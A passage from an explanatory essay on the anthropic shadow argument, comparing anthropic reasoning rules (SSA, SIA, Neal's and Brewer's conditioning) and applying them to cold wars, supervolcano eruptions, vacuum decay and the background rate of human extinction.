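| One planet, second cold war ahead, then a billion people | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| One planet, second cold war ahead, then a trillion people | 9.8% | 1.1% |
| Hundred planets, everyone in the reference class | 2.0% | 1.1% |
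| Hundred planets, only survivors in the reference class | 50% | 1.1% |

In every row but the last, someone who uses SSA becomes much less worried after surviving. She stays somewhat more worried than someone who uses SIA, but Trammell argues that this difference comes from the Doomsday argument, which already made her more worried before the danger, and not from the value of survival as evidence. In Taylor's original model, a person who lives before a cold war and knows that one is coming gives the high risk 50% under SIA. Under SSA she gives it 64%, because an early end would make it less surprising that she was born early. If humanity survives, her successors should give it 1.1% under either rule. Survival therefore moves belief further under SSA than under SIA, the opposite of what the shadow predicts. When a second war lies ahead, part of the Doomsday worry remains, because nobody knows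 yet how many people will live in the future.

The gap between the rules in the case of a hundred planets is also easy to close. It arises only if all the planets share one latent risk, which is a strange assumption if the risk depends on the political systems of particular countries. If half the planets have a high risk and half a low one, the total population no longer depends on which kind you live on, and SSA gives odds of 90 to 1. SSA gives nearly the same odds if the universe contains many observers whose number doesn't depend on cold wars. With ten trillion of them in the reference class, the odds are 89 to 1.

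The last row is the full anthropic shadow. Suppose a person counts only people living after a cold war as observers she might have been. Both universes contain such people, and they all have the same evidence she has, so her survival gives her no evidence about the danger. She is in the same position as the visitor whose guide was certain to show him a wolf. If we accept many planets, a shared risk and this reference class, the argument for the shadow is valid.

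The weak point is the reference class. Neal proposes testing such choices by imagining a companion who has the same information as you but a different relation to the danger, and checking whether the two of you can agree. Suppose each planet has a moon with one astronaut on it, who will live through whatever happens below. An astronaut who sees his planet survive should think low risk 90 times as likely as high risk, since the planet had a 90% chance of surviving if the risk was low and a 1% chance if it was high. He radios down to a survivor, who has exactly the same facts but says the odds are even, so at least one of them is reasoning badly.

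A defender of the shadow can make them agree by putting the survivors into the astronaut's reference class too. But then, before he looks at his planet, the astronaut must think the high risk 90 times as likely as the low one, merely because he is an astronaut and not one of the survivors, who would be more numerous if the risk were low. Looking down then brings him back to even odds. Giving up the narrow class seems much more reasonable. Neal goes further and rejects reference classes altogether. He argues that a prior reflects what you believe about the world, while deciding who counts as one of us is at most an ethical judgement, which shouldn't affect what you believe about asteroids or wars.

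### Using everything you remember

Neal's own rule, Full Non-indexical Conditioning, uses neither SSA nor SIA. You take into account everything you know, including all your memories, down to the name of your kindergarten teacher, but only as the fact that *somebody* with exactly these memories exists. You leave out the fact that this person is you, which philosophers call an indexical fact.

The details of your memories matter because any given person who might have had them has only a tiny probability, ε, of actually having them. The probability that someone with your memories exists is then about ε times the number of such people. Your memories include growing up after a cold war that ended without extinction, so only people in that position count. In Taylor's model there are a billion of them if humanity survives, which has a probability of 1% under high risk and 90% under low risk, so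 the odds are again 90 to 1 in favor of low risk. The number of people who will live later doesn't change the odds, since none of them could have your memories, and neither does having a hundred planets. Neal's rule gives the same answers as SIA in every row of the table, without needing a reference class.

This rule works only if the universe is not so large that it contains exact duplicates of you. Neal estimates that a human brain could hold at least 10 to the power of 30 billion different sets of memories, while the observable universe has room for perhaps 10⁴² observers, so the whole universe could be vastly larger than the part we observe before the rule failed. In an infinite universe, somebody with your memories is certain to exist whether the risk was high or low. The shadow then returns, but it affects all other evidence too, because somebody is also certain to remember any reading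 an instrument might give. For now, Neal advises ignoring infinity, as everyone does in daily life.

Stuart Armstrong objects that the rule is inconsistent over time. In his example in *Anthropics*, there is either one of you or ten identical copies, at even odds, and every copy is about to toss a coin twenty times. Before the tosses, all the copies have the same memories, so somebody with your memories exists either way, and the odds stay even. After the tosses, each copy remembers its own sequence. Ten copies had about ten times as good a chance as one of producing the sequence you remember, so you should now think ten copies about ten times as likely as one. This happens whatever sequence you get. You therefore know before the tosses that you will later be 91% sure of something you now think is 50% likely, but the rule doesn't let you raise your estimate yet. If the copies later forget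 all but the last toss, their confidence drops to about 67%.

Neal's paper suggests an answer, because he denies that realistic copies would ever have identical experiences. In a similar puzzle, he points out that a fly on the wall might crawl up in one case and down in another, and that a slightly different heart rate would affect a person's thoughts. If so, the stage of even odds hardly exists. That seems a fair reply for human beings but a poor one for a general theory of reasoning, because nothing rules out exact copies in principle. In an earlier post, *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities*, Armstrong finds similar faults in the other rules. Under SIA, a person can also know which way her belief is about to move, and under SSA she can change the probability of a past coin toss by deciding whether to create more copies of herself. He concludes that agents with copies should stop asking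 for probabilities and ask only what to do. Some readers would rather accept these oddities. One pointed out that a person who may have just been copied no longer knows that she is the original, so a predictable change of belief need not be a mistake. None of this affects a survivor of the Cold War, who has no copies and whose memories are already unlike anyone else's.

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, put back the fact that Neal leaves out. In their version, Full Indexical Conditioning, a reasoner called Alice takes into account that a person with her exact memories exists *and* that this person was selected from all the observers there are. The probability of both together is

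P(Alice exists) × P(Alice is selected, given that she exists).

The first factor is Neal's, and the second is 1/N if there are N observers, as in SSA. Neal had considered this combination but set it aside because he thought it would require each person to have some mystical essence beyond her memories. Brewer and colleagues reply that it requires neither such an essence nor a real lottery. They imagine a professor who writes a program that draws conclusions from its user's memories. If the universe contains N observers, the professor cannot predict which one will use the program.

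The second factor is there because Neal's rule can make people very confident about the universe on very little evidence. Suppose Alice has no idea how often life arises on a suitable planet, and gives equal weight to every order of magnitude down to some tiny frequency. Under Neal's rule, her existence makes her 99.9% sure that life arises on more than one such planet in a thousand. If she uses Full Indexical Conditioning instead, she learns only that the universe was reasonably likely to produce at least one observer somewhere. The drawback is that this implies a mild form of the Doomsday argument, which Brewer and colleagues accept.

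For a survivor of one cold war on one planet, the answer is again 90 to 1, because N is the same in both remaining worlds. In the other situations the results match SSA. But Brewer and colleagues also require the reference class to be at least as large as the group the question is about. If Alice wants to know what proportion of people in the United Kingdom are Welsh, she has to imagine herself selected from the whole United Kingdom. Likewise, a survivor who wants to know how many people get through cold wars can't imagine herself selected only from those who did. The requirement therefore excludes the class that produces a full shadow.

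They also argue that, once the class is large enough, enlarging it further doesn't affect any substantive conclusion, because this only multiplies the result by another proportion, such as the United Kingdom's share of the world's people. That is harmless when the new proportion is unrelated to the question, but with extinction it is related, because a dangerous universe contains fewer people. In the case of a hundred planets, adding the ten trillion unaffected observers changes the odds from 48:1 to 89:1, though a survivor would conclude either way that the risk was probably low.

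Brewer and colleagues also consider someone who survives a catastrophe that kills almost everybody. If Alice knew that she was the last human alive, the factor of 1/N would make a large past population less likely, giving her some reason to suspect that fewer people had lived than the history books say. Neal gives a similar case, in which a person on a remote island knows that an asteroid's shock wave will reach her last, and he treats the conclusion as absurd. Brewer and colleagues accept the conclusion, but add that Alice's knowledge of history would easily outweigh this reason for suspicion. They also doubt that she could find out that she was the last. She can easily find out that she is alive, which they take as some evidence that a large part of humanity is alive too.

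## Supervolcanoes: estimating eruptions that could have ended us

About 74,000 years ago, the supervolcano Toba erupted on the island of Sumatra. According to one speculative estimate, it left only about a thousand people alive. Unlike cold wars, supervolcanoes erupt again and again, and a species can live through an eruption, so survivors trying to estimate the risk can dig up and count the traces of past eruptions. The anthropic shadow argument was originally about counts like these.

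Ćirković and colleagues think the shadow affects our estimate of a danger if the danger could have destroyed our species or its ancestors, we are sufficiently uncertain about it, and we estimate its frequency mainly from traces on Earth. They name asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby exploding stars and extreme solar flares. Some of these also leave evidence elsewhere. Astronomers can watch stars explode in other galaxies, and the Moon has craters, although in 2010 nobody could date enough of them precisely. Supervolcanoes are the clearest example because nearly all our evidence about them is on Earth.

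### Where the factor of 5.5 comes from

The model in the 2010 paper covers a single period, such as a million years. P is the chance that a huge eruption happens in that period, and Q is the chance that humanity survives if it does. The main example uses P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1.

Suppose that 50 of 100 planets like ours have an eruption, and that the inhabitants survive on five of those 50. That leaves 55 inhabited planets, and the inhabitants of five of them, or 1 in 11, can find an eruption in their past. But the chance of an eruption was 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times as high.

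In general, the probability that survivors have an eruption in their past is PQ/(1 − P + PQ). Dividing P by this gives what Ćirković and colleagues call the overconfidence parameter:

η = (1 − P + PQ)/Q

If every species survives eruptions, η is 1 and there is no discrepancy. If the probability of an eruption, P, is 0.5, η is 5.5 when one species in ten survives an eruption and 50.5 when one in a hundred does. η is also larger when eruptions are rarer. If the probability of surviving an eruption, Q, is 0.1, η approaches 10 as P approaches zero.

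Ćirković had already used the same example and numbers in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), three years before the 2010 paper, and concluded that "we tend to underestimate the true catastrophic risk". His reason was that a huge catastrophe could happen tomorrow, but we could never find the traces of one that happened yesterday, because we would not be here. The 2010 paper makes a similar point about asteroids. We could not discover that one 100 km across had hit the Earth in the last million years, so we shouldn't conclude from the lack of evidence that such impacts almost never happen.

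As Q approaches zero, η grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues therefore make their strongest claim in the paper, that if a kind of disaster is sure to kill everybody, history can give us no confidence in any estimate of how likely it is.

The arithmetic is correct. If the chance of an eruption is 1/2, survivors will on average find eruptions in only 1/11 of the periods in their past. But this calculation starts with a known chance and derives the likely record. A survivor has to estimate the chance from the record, so she also has to consider which other chances could have produced it.

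### Working back from the record

Thomas works through this problem with a character called Jack, who lives on a planet where an eruption happens in each period with the same unknown probability p. Jack knows that each eruption leaves survivors with probability q. He checks the geological record of n periods and finds k eruptions, all of which left survivors.

A period without an eruption has probability 1 − p, and a period with an eruption that leaves survivors has probability pq. The probability of Jack's whole history is therefore

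(pq)ᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = qᵏ × pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

To use Bayes's rule, Jack compares this number for different values of p. The factor qᵏ is the same for all of them, so it cancels, leaving the likelihood for a coin that has landed heads k times in n tosses. This likelihood is highest at p = k/n, where the slope of its logarithm, k/p − (n − k)/(1 − p), is zero. Jack's evidence therefore best supports a value of p equal to the frequency he observed, however deadly the eruptions are.

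A longer record makes the likelihood peak more sharply at that frequency. If Jack starts with a uniform prior, his expected chance of an eruption after k eruptions in n periods is (k + 1)/(n + 2). That is 15% after one eruption in 11 periods and 9.8% after ten in 110. The observed frequency is 9.1% in both cases.

Whether he should multiply this frequency by 5.5 matters a great deal. If nine in ten eruptions are fatal, a 1/11 chance of an eruption gives his species about an 8% chance of dying out in the next period, while a 1/2 chance of an eruption gives it a 45% chance.

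The 2010 paper contains the formula that removes the correction. When Ćirković and colleagues extend their model to a series of possible disasters, they write the probability of a survivor's history as the probability for a coin multiplied by a factor for lethality. For a fixed lethality, this factor doesn't depend on how often disasters happen. In their example, with four possible disasters and two in the record, the formula gives the highest probability when the chance of a disaster is 1/2, which is the observed frequency. But they used the formula mainly to work out how many worlds of each kind would still contain observers. They concluded, correctly, that the surviving worlds would be a strongly biased selection. The bias is towards safe worlds, so it gives a survivor a reason to think her own world is safer than she would otherwise suppose.

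### Few eruptions on dangerous planets

It may seem odd that survivors on a planet with a chance of 1/2 should expect a record of 1/11, while survivors with a record of 1/11 should not expect a chance of 1/2. Counting planets shows how both can be true. Suppose there are a million planets where the chance of an eruption is 1/2 in each period, and another million where it is 1/11. As before, one eruption in ten leaves survivors. After eleven periods, these are roughly the numbers:

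| Chance of an eruption per period | Planets at the start | Planets with survivors | Planets with survivors and exactly one past eruption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | 1,000,000 | 1,393 | 537 |
| 1/11 | 1,000,000 | 391,000 | 38,554 |

The 1,393 dangerous planets with survivors have had one eruption each on average, or one in eleven periods, so 5.5 is the right correction for them. But about 98.6% of the planets with exactly one past eruption have a chance of 1/11, and their inhabitants would be right to take the record at face value.

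Suppose everyone with that record multiplied it by 5.5 anyway. They would expect life to end on 45% of their 39,091 planets in the next period, or about 17,600, but it would end on about 3,400.

Thomas explains the mistake by dividing Jack's evidence into two parts. Before Jack checks the geological record, he knows that no eruption has been fatal. In the table, this favours the lower chance by 281 to 1. He then finds one eruption in the record. Among planets with survivors, 39% of the dangerous ones have had exactly one eruption, compared with 10% of the safer ones, so this discovery favours the *higher* chance by about 4 to 1. Together, the two parts favour the lower chance by 72 to 1.

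The argument for the shadow is partly right, because once Jack has taken his survival into account, finding an eruption should raise his estimate of how common eruptions are. But it leaves out how confident he already was that they were rare. A longer record doesn't help the argument, because it strengthens both parts of the evidence. If Jack finds ten eruptions in 110 periods, the discovery favours a chance of 1/2 over 1/11 by about 840,000 to 1, but his survival had already favoured 1/11 by about 3 × 10²⁴ to 1.

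Thomas calls this base-rate neglect, which means judging a hypothesis by new evidence without considering how probable it was before. His example is a medical test that comes back negative for only 1% of people with a disease and for everyone without it. A negative result is strong evidence of health, but a patient who was 99.9% likely to have the disease before the test is still about 91% likely to have it after testing negative.

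Whether Ćirković and colleagues make this mistake depends on what they mean. They write that the true probability of the eruption in their example is "5.5 times our initial estimate". Thomas takes the "initial estimate" to be the observed frequency, though he admits that their exact position is unclear to him. The sentence is true if it only compares a known probability of eruption with the average frequency in survivors' records. But they also say that risk analysts should correct their estimates upwards, and that conclusion requires Thomas's reading.

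The cancellation holds even if some catastrophes make observers more likely. Ćirković points out in the 2007 paper that the asteroid that struck 65 million years ago, when the dinosaurs died out, cleared the way for other animals, and that humans might never have evolved if it had been much smaller. If some catastrophes helped produce us, we should expect to find them in our past. But the derivation still works if we replace qᵏ with any other probability that observers arise after a given history. As long as that probability depends only on what happened, and the observers know what happened, it is the same for every p and cancels. If erosion has erased part of the record, geologists have to correct for that, as they would on a planet where no eruption could kill anybody.

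### Eruptions that nobody survives

When Q is zero, Jack can infer from being alive that there have been no eruptions, without checking the geological record. So it may seem that he can't learn anything about the chance of an eruption from his planet's history.

Thomas agrees that the record adds nothing to what Jack already knows. But Jack also knows that his planet has had inhabitants for n periods, which is itself evidence of safety. Thomas illustrates this by changing the story of the fishing net whose holes are too big to hold small fish. Suppose you know that the net's maker designed it to catch every fish in the pond. The large holes are then good evidence that the pond has no small fish, even though you could not have caught one.

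So the claim that history gives us no confidence is too strong. After 100 periods, someone who started with a uniform prior should put the chance of a fatal eruption in the next period at 1 in 102. The overconfidence parameter can't correct this estimate because it multiplies the observed frequency, which is always zero for an event that kills everybody.

A weaker version of the claim is true, though. A history of 100 periods can't show that the chance of an eruption in each period is far below 1 in 100. A species has about a 90% probability of surviving that long if the chance is 1 in 1,000, and is almost certain to if it is 1 in a million, so survival gives almost no reason to prefer either figure. But this limit doesn't depend on the eruption being fatal, since 100 tails in a row would leave the same doubt about whether a coin's chance of heads is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million.

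### From a coin to an Earthling

A defender of the shadow may object that these calculations assume Jack is like a person tossing a coin, which is the point in dispute, since a coin doesn't kill the person who tosses it. Thomas answers with four cases that start with a coin and end with Jack, each differing from the one before in a single respect.

Jacob tosses a coin many times and becomes confident that its chance of landing heads is close to the frequency he observes, an inference nobody objects to.

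Now suppose Jacob has a dog, Gemma. Each time the coin lands heads, she barks with a known probability, 1 − q, but she never barks. Her silence suggests that there were few heads, just as Jack's survival suggests that there were few eruptions. But Jacob has counted the heads. If there were k of them, the probability that she stayed silent is qᵏ whatever the chance of heads, so her silence gives him no further information about the coin, and his estimate should be the same as it would be without the dog. This example shows that the absence of one kind of event need not distort an estimate based on the others.

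In the next case, the observer is Jill, a Martian who studies eruptions on Earth and is in no danger from them. An eruption corresponds to heads, and a fatal eruption to a bark. Jill learns that there have been k eruptions, none of them fatal. The only important change is that fatal eruptions affect how many people ever live, whereas Gemma's barking presumably doesn't. If Jill can reason as Jacob does, this difference doesn't matter either.

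Jack is the last case. If there had been a fatal eruption, Jill would have seen it, but Jack would never have existed. The argument for the shadow relies on this difference. The astronaut who watched his planet survive a cold war was in much the same position as Jill. Thomas makes the comparison stricter by letting Jack and Jill share everything they know except his knowledge that he is Jack and hers that she is Jill. Both know the value of q, the history of the Earth, and that Jack and Jill exist, and each knows that he or she is one of the two.

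This could justify different estimates only if "I am Jack" were more probable for some values of p than for others, given everything they both know. But whatever p is, each of them could be either of exactly two people, and it is natural to treat the two as equally likely. So finding out which one he is gives Jack no reason to change his mind about eruptions.

A defender might reply that Jack, unlike Jill, can be certain from the start that there has been no fatal eruption. Thomas thinks this is a mistake. Jack knows this only because he knows there are still Earthlings in his own time, and Jill knows that too. If Jack didn't know who he was, he would have to consider that he might be a Martian.

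### Matching belief to chance

The step from the dog to the Martian is the most open to dispute. Jacob's calculation assumes that if the coin has a chance p of landing heads, he should believe to degree p that it will. This is an instance of what the philosopher David Lewis called the Principal Principle, the rule that you should usually match your beliefs to the chances you know. But the rule doesn't specify whether you should do this before or after taking into account who you are, and in some cases you can't do both.

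Suppose ten people will exist if a fair coin lands heads and a hundred if it lands tails. Jacob exists in either case. He knows all this, but at first he doesn't know which person he is, and he gives heads a probability of 1/2. Then he learns that he is Jacob. He had a 1/10 chance of being Jacob if there are ten people, and a 1/100 chance if there are a hundred. This favours heads by 10 to 1, so he should now be 91% sure that the coin landed heads. He would end up at 1/2 only if he had started by giving heads a probability of 1/11.

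Jill faces the same choice, because fatal eruptions reduce the number of people. If she matches her beliefs to the chances before she knows who she is, she will think fatal eruptions more likely than their chance once she finds out. In that case, she can't simply copy Jacob's reasoning about his coin.

Thomas thinks she should match them afterwards. He argues that the rule is compelling in normal situations, and that having no idea who, where or when you are isn't one. It would also be strange if we couldn't estimate the bias of a coin without first working out how many people will live as a result of each toss. *Doomsday and Objective Chance* (Thomas 2021) develops a version of Lewis's principle that supports this choice and blocks the Doomsday argument. Other approaches imagine a reasoner who doesn't yet know who she is. Brewer and colleagues use that idea to explain their method, although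 they too call it "somewhat strange".

Someone who prefers to match beliefs to chances at the earlier point is following the self-sampling assumption. Lukas Finnveden, who commented on Thomas's paper, noticed that Thomas effectively rejects it here. But Finnveden argued that Jack and Jill should agree if both use the assumption with the same reference class. If they are more pessimistic than Jacob would be, it is because a dangerous Earth will probably have fewer people in the future, which is the Doomsday argument again.

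This pessimism doesn't restore the factor of 5.5. The record of ten eruptions in 110 periods favours a chance of 1/11 over 1/2 by about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ to 1. Under the self-sampling assumption, with all human beings in the reference class, we also divide the probability of each possible world by the number of people in it. If the total number of people who ever live could be at most a million times the number who have lived so far, this division can reduce the odds by at most a factor of a million, which still leaves them above 10¹² to 1. The division would matter more with a short record.

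### The planet with a blue sky

Toby Crisford's *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022) reached the same conclusion two years before Thomas's paper, using an example in which nobody dies. On an imaginary planet, catastrophes happen at random, and each one may permanently turn the sky from blue to green. After a million years, the sky is still blue. The inhabitants can reason that planets with blue skies have usually had fewer catastrophes than the true rate would suggest, so their own record must underestimate that rate.

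This is the argument for the shadow with a blue sky in place of survival, and here it is clearly wrong. The inhabitants have counted the catastrophes. Once they know the number, k, the colour of the sky can't tell them anything more about the rate. The argument looks plausible because we can also write the likelihood in another way:

P(k and blue | p) = P(blue | p) × P(k | blue and p)

The second factor favours a higher rate than the record shows, but the first favours a lower one, and the two cancel. The anthropic shadow appears only if we ignore the first factor. Crisford asks what could justify ignoring it when the catastrophe kills people instead of changing the sky.

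One possible justification is that we should never be surprised to exist. Crisford rejects this partly because it would mean we don't need other planets to explain why the Earth is so well suited to life. The usual explanation is that there are a great many planets, so some were bound to be suitable. The view could also lead to bad decisions, as it did with the two guns. If we could move to a second planet, and knew only that one of the two had far more catastrophes, it would be foolish to ignore our own planet's quiet past.

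The other possible justification is that there are many inhabited planets and we should compare ourselves only with observers at the same point in their planet's history. This does produce a shadow, as in the case of a hundred planets with cold wars. But Crisford doubts that anyone can define "the same point" outside a simple model. It could mean 4.5 billion years after a planet forms, 3.7 billion years after life begins, or 100,000 years after language appears. Crisford also applies a test from Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2010 paper. In *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom writes that "insensitivity (within limits) to the choice of reference class" is what makes anthropic reasoning scientifically respectable, and he rejects the Doomsday argument for failing this test. The anthropic shadow seems to fail it too. In the discussion of Thomas's paper, Trammell and Finnveden agreed that the 2010 paper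 contains no argument for the special reference class it would need.

### What readers objected

Jonas Moss, commenting on Crisford's post, thought Crisford had used the wrong likelihood. An observer with a bird's-eye view can see every planet, including those whose skies have turned green, but we have only a worm's-eye view because we could never find ourselves on a planet where everyone had died. Moss therefore argued that we should treat our survival as given and use only the second factor.

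For a record of one eruption in eleven periods, this method best supports a chance of 1/2, so it gives exactly the correction of 5.5. Moss defended it by imagining someone who looks at one world after another until she finds one with a blue sky, and then shows it to you. She is certain to show you a blue sky, so you learn nothing from its colour. In the table of planets, this would be like restarting each planet that died out until it got through eleven periods. All two million would then have survivors, and finding a single eruption would favour the higher chance by about 4 to 1. Crisford replied that nobody went looking for a world with people. If there was only one world, it might have ended up with no people.

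Moss eventually gave up the objection because of what it implies about the future. From the worm's-eye view, the sky is always blue, so the probability that it will turn green tomorrow is zero. Someone worried about extinction can't accept that. To keep the objection, she would have to treat her survival as certain when she learns from the past but uncertain when she decides what to do next, which Moss concluded is incoherent. Moss was still uncomfortable pretending that we could have observed our own non-existence.

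Another reader accepted both effects but denied that they could cancel exactly, arguing that if they did, nobody could learn anything from history. Crisford answered that only the colour of the sky becomes irrelevant, and that the inhabitants still learn about the danger by counting catastrophes.

When Thomas's paper appeared, a reader named Will Howard objected to its implications for decisions. In his example, Jack draws a ball from a jar in every round and puts it back, and a red ball means extinction. Eventually he must choose between one more draw and a fixed 10% risk of extinction. He can reach this choice only if he has never drawn a red ball. If he updates on having survived, then after enough rounds he will always choose to draw again, even if the jar is full of red balls. Howard thought Jack would do better to stick to his original estimate of the risk.

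An example shows why this is wrong. Suppose 10,000 players have jars with 5% red balls and another 10,000 have jars with 25%, so each player's original estimate is 15%. After ten rounds, 5,987 of the first group and 563 of the second survive. If they stick to their original estimate, they will all choose the fixed risk, and 655 will die. If they update, each will put the risk of another draw at 6.7% and choose to draw, and only about 440 will die. The 563 players with the dangerous jars would have done better with the fixed risk, but they can't know which jars they have. Howard wrote a program to simulate the game, found that updating was the better strategy, and withdrew the objection.

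Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom don't seem to have published a reply to either critic. Alexey Turchin, who defends the shadow, takes their equation to give the actual probability of a natural catastrophe. He says that a counterargument based on the self-indication assumption fails for the Earth's habitability. Thomas's argument doesn't depend on that assumption, so it is unaffected even if Turchin is right on this point. In April 2026, the reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum still stated as fact that observed frequencies lead us to underestimate the risk of extinction, and it cited the model of Ćirković and colleagues as a way to correct for this.

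### Our planet and the average planet

The blogger Scott Alexander asked about Thomas's paper why selection should distort our estimates of good conditions but not our estimates of dangers. His question shows where a selection effect does remain. Most planets probably can't support life, but every observer lives on one that can, so she would be wrong to conclude that planets are usually habitable.

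Trammell replied that the two cases are alike. Our long survival is evidence that *this* planet is hospitable, with a suitable atmosphere and few supervolcanoes. It doesn't follow that other planets are hospitable too.

The difference can be large. Suppose the chance of an eruption in each period is 1/2 on half of all planets and 1/10 on the other half. One eruption in ten leaves survivors, as before. After ten periods, more than 99% of the planets with survivors are of the safer kind. The average chance of an eruption was 30% across all the planets at the start, but it is about 10% across those that still have inhabitants. A survivor who thinks her own planet is fairly safe is almost certainly right, but if she assumes it is typical of the planets that once had life, she underestimates the average danger by a factor of three.

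Ćirković's 2007 paper was largely about planets in general, and criticised the "rare Earth" hypothesis, which holds that complex life needs such special conditions that it must be very uncommon. Some supporters of the hypothesis argue that the Earth has had an unusually favourable number of catastrophes. Ćirković answered that we can't judge what is usual from our own planet's past, and have to look at other planetary systems. One of his examples is Tau Ceti, a nearby Sun-like star. Its dust disc suggests that it has about ten times as much comet and asteroid material as the Solar System, so any Earth-like planet there has probably suffered far more impacts than ours.

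## Vacuum decay and the age of humanity: looking for evidence outside our own survival

Astronomers can also look beyond the Earth for evidence about disasters that would leave nobody alive. Some people feared that a particle accelerator at Brookhaven, in New York State, might destroy the planet, and physicists wrote a technical report on three ways this could happen. A collision might create a black hole that swallows the Earth, or a "strangelet", a lump of exotic matter that turns ordinary matter into more of itself. It might also trigger vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state, and if one small region dropped to a lower state, the change would spread outwards at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

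The report was reassuring because cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, cause violent collisions all the time. If such collisions were dangerous, natural ones would almost certainly cause a disaster long before an accelerator did. But Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, objected that the Earth's long survival doesn't show that such disasters are rare, because "observers are by definition in places lucky enough to have avoided destruction". They thought a typical region of space might be sterilised every 10,000 years and our survival wouldn't rule this out. They therefore looked for a limit that would convince someone who gives survival no weight.

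They began with objects whose destruction would have left us unharmed. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole or a ball of strange matter in the past 4.6 billion years. If one had, its gravity would still pull on the other planets, and astronomers would have noticed. But a collapsing planet might throw out particles that destroy its neighbours too, in which case observers would only find themselves among intact planets. Evidence from other stars partly addresses this problem. Astronomers have seen some planets block part of their star's light, so those planets haven't collapsed. Stars would also catch the dangerous particles more easily than planets do, yet many stars are more than 10 billion years old.

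None of this evidence helps us estimate the risk of vacuum decay. The bubble travels as fast as light, so we would not see a distant star vanish until the bubble reached us. A disaster that spread more slowly would show up as dark spheres in the sky, but as long as we survived, we would see a sky full of old stars however often the vacuum decayed.

### A planet that formed late

Tegmark and Bostrom used as evidence the time when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Let τ be the typical time between disasters in one region of space. If disasters happen at a constant rate, the probability that a region is still intact after time t is e^(−t/τ).

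Suppose two habitable planets need the same time to produce observers, but one formed 5 billion years after the Big Bang and the other formed when the Earth did. The later planet's region must stay intact for an extra 4.1 billion years. The probability of this is 66% if τ is 10 billion years, 1.7% if τ is 1 billion years, and about 1 in 10^178,000 if τ is 10,000 years. So if disasters are frequent, nearly all observers live on planets that formed early. An observer on a late planet therefore has a reason to think that disasters are rare, even if she takes her own existence for granted.

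For the full calculation, let f(t) be the rate at which habitable planets form at time t. Among planets with observers, formation times are then spread in proportion to

f(t) × e^(−t/τ).

The time that observers take to appear doesn't affect this. If they take time s, the region has to last for t + s, and e^(−(t + s)/τ) = e^(−t/τ) × e^(−s/τ). The second factor is the same for early and late planets, so it cancels. This assumes that observers don't evolve faster on planets that form later.

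Tegmark and Bostrom took f from a published estimate that allows for the slow build-up of heavy elements and the damage from exploding stars. They found that if τ were below 2.5 billion years, fewer than 5% of observers would live on a planet that formed as late as ours. This rules out such values at 95% confidence. The lower limit on τ is 1.6 billion years at 99% confidence and 1.1 billion at 99.9%.

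They conclude that a natural disaster is highly unlikely to annihilate life on Earth in the next billion years, but their limit doesn't support a claim that strong. If τ were 1.1 billion years, the chance of a disaster within a billion years would be about 60%. The limit is still very reassuring on a human scale, since it puts the risk over the next century below one in ten million.

A limit on how often nature causes these disasters also limits the risk from accelerators. According to the Brookhaven report, nature would trigger them at least 1,000 times as often as an accelerator would. If nature triggers them less than once in a billion years, the probability that an accelerator causes one is at most 10⁻¹² per year. The argument covers only experiments that repeat what nature already does, so it gives no limit for nuclear war or engineered diseases.

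The estimate of planet formation could shift the results by about 20%, and Tegmark and Bostrom expect their other simplifications to matter less. One of these simplifications makes the limit too weak. Jordi Miralda-Escudé pointed out to them that the volume of space from which a bubble could have reached us grows with time. If bubbles form at a constant rate per unit of volume, the chance of escaping them all can fall as e^(−(t/τ)⁴), so fast decay would make late planets even harder to explain.

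*Empirical constraints on vacuum decay in the stringy landscape* (2007) takes the opposite view. It argues that if space contains infinitely many regions as large as the one we can observe, some will stay intact however fast the vacuum decays, so our existence would set no lower limit on the vacuum's lifetime. Neal's rule has the same problem in an infinite universe, where somebody with your memories is certain to exist. The argument from the Earth's age is less vulnerable because it depends on how many observers live on planets that formed as late as ours, rather than on whether any observers exist. Fast decay would make such observers extremely rare even in an infinite universe, if proportions are meaningful there at all.

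### The age of our species

People could also become extinct without the Earth being destroyed. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used the age of *Homo sapiens* to estimate how likely this is from all natural causes combined, including causes that nobody has thought of. If the chance of extinction is a constant μ per year, a species lasts at least t years with probability e^(−μt). With t at 200,000, a risk of 1 in 87,000 per year would have given us a 10% chance of lasting this long, and a risk of 1 in 14,000 per year would have given us a chance of about one in a million.

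They treat the first figure as a limit that probably holds and the second as nearly certain. Both get stricter if we count from an earlier date:

| Starting point | Years survived | Annual risk probably below | Annual risk almost certainly below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
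| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

These figures take survival at face value, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues worried that this might be a mistake. If people need a long time to develop language, writing and science, then anyone able to study the human past will find a long one, even if extinction is a constant threat. To correct for this, they assumed that observers appear at some time S after the species does, and asked how probable our record is *given* that the species lasts long enough to produce observers. They tried four models of S:

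- observers appear by a single lucky step, which is equally likely in every year;
- they appear by a single step that becomes more likely over time, perhaps because the population grows;
- they appear after several steps in a row, each of which happens by chance;
- they appear after a fixed time, with no luck involved.

Under the first model, the correction makes little difference. Even if observers normally take billions of years to appear, the limit of 1 in 87,000 only loosens to about 1 in 53,000, and the stricter one to about 1 in 12,000. The change is small because species that face a high risk can only produce observers by doing so quickly. If a species typically lasts 1,000 years and observers typically need a million, the few species that do produce observers will have taken about 1,000 years on average, so their observers will see a short history. A record of 200,000 years is therefore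 strong evidence against such a high risk, even after the correction.

The fourth model removes this protection. If observers always take 200,000 years to appear, every species that has just produced them has a record of exactly that length, so it can learn nothing about the risk from that record. Nearly the same is true in the second and third models if early observers are unlikely enough.

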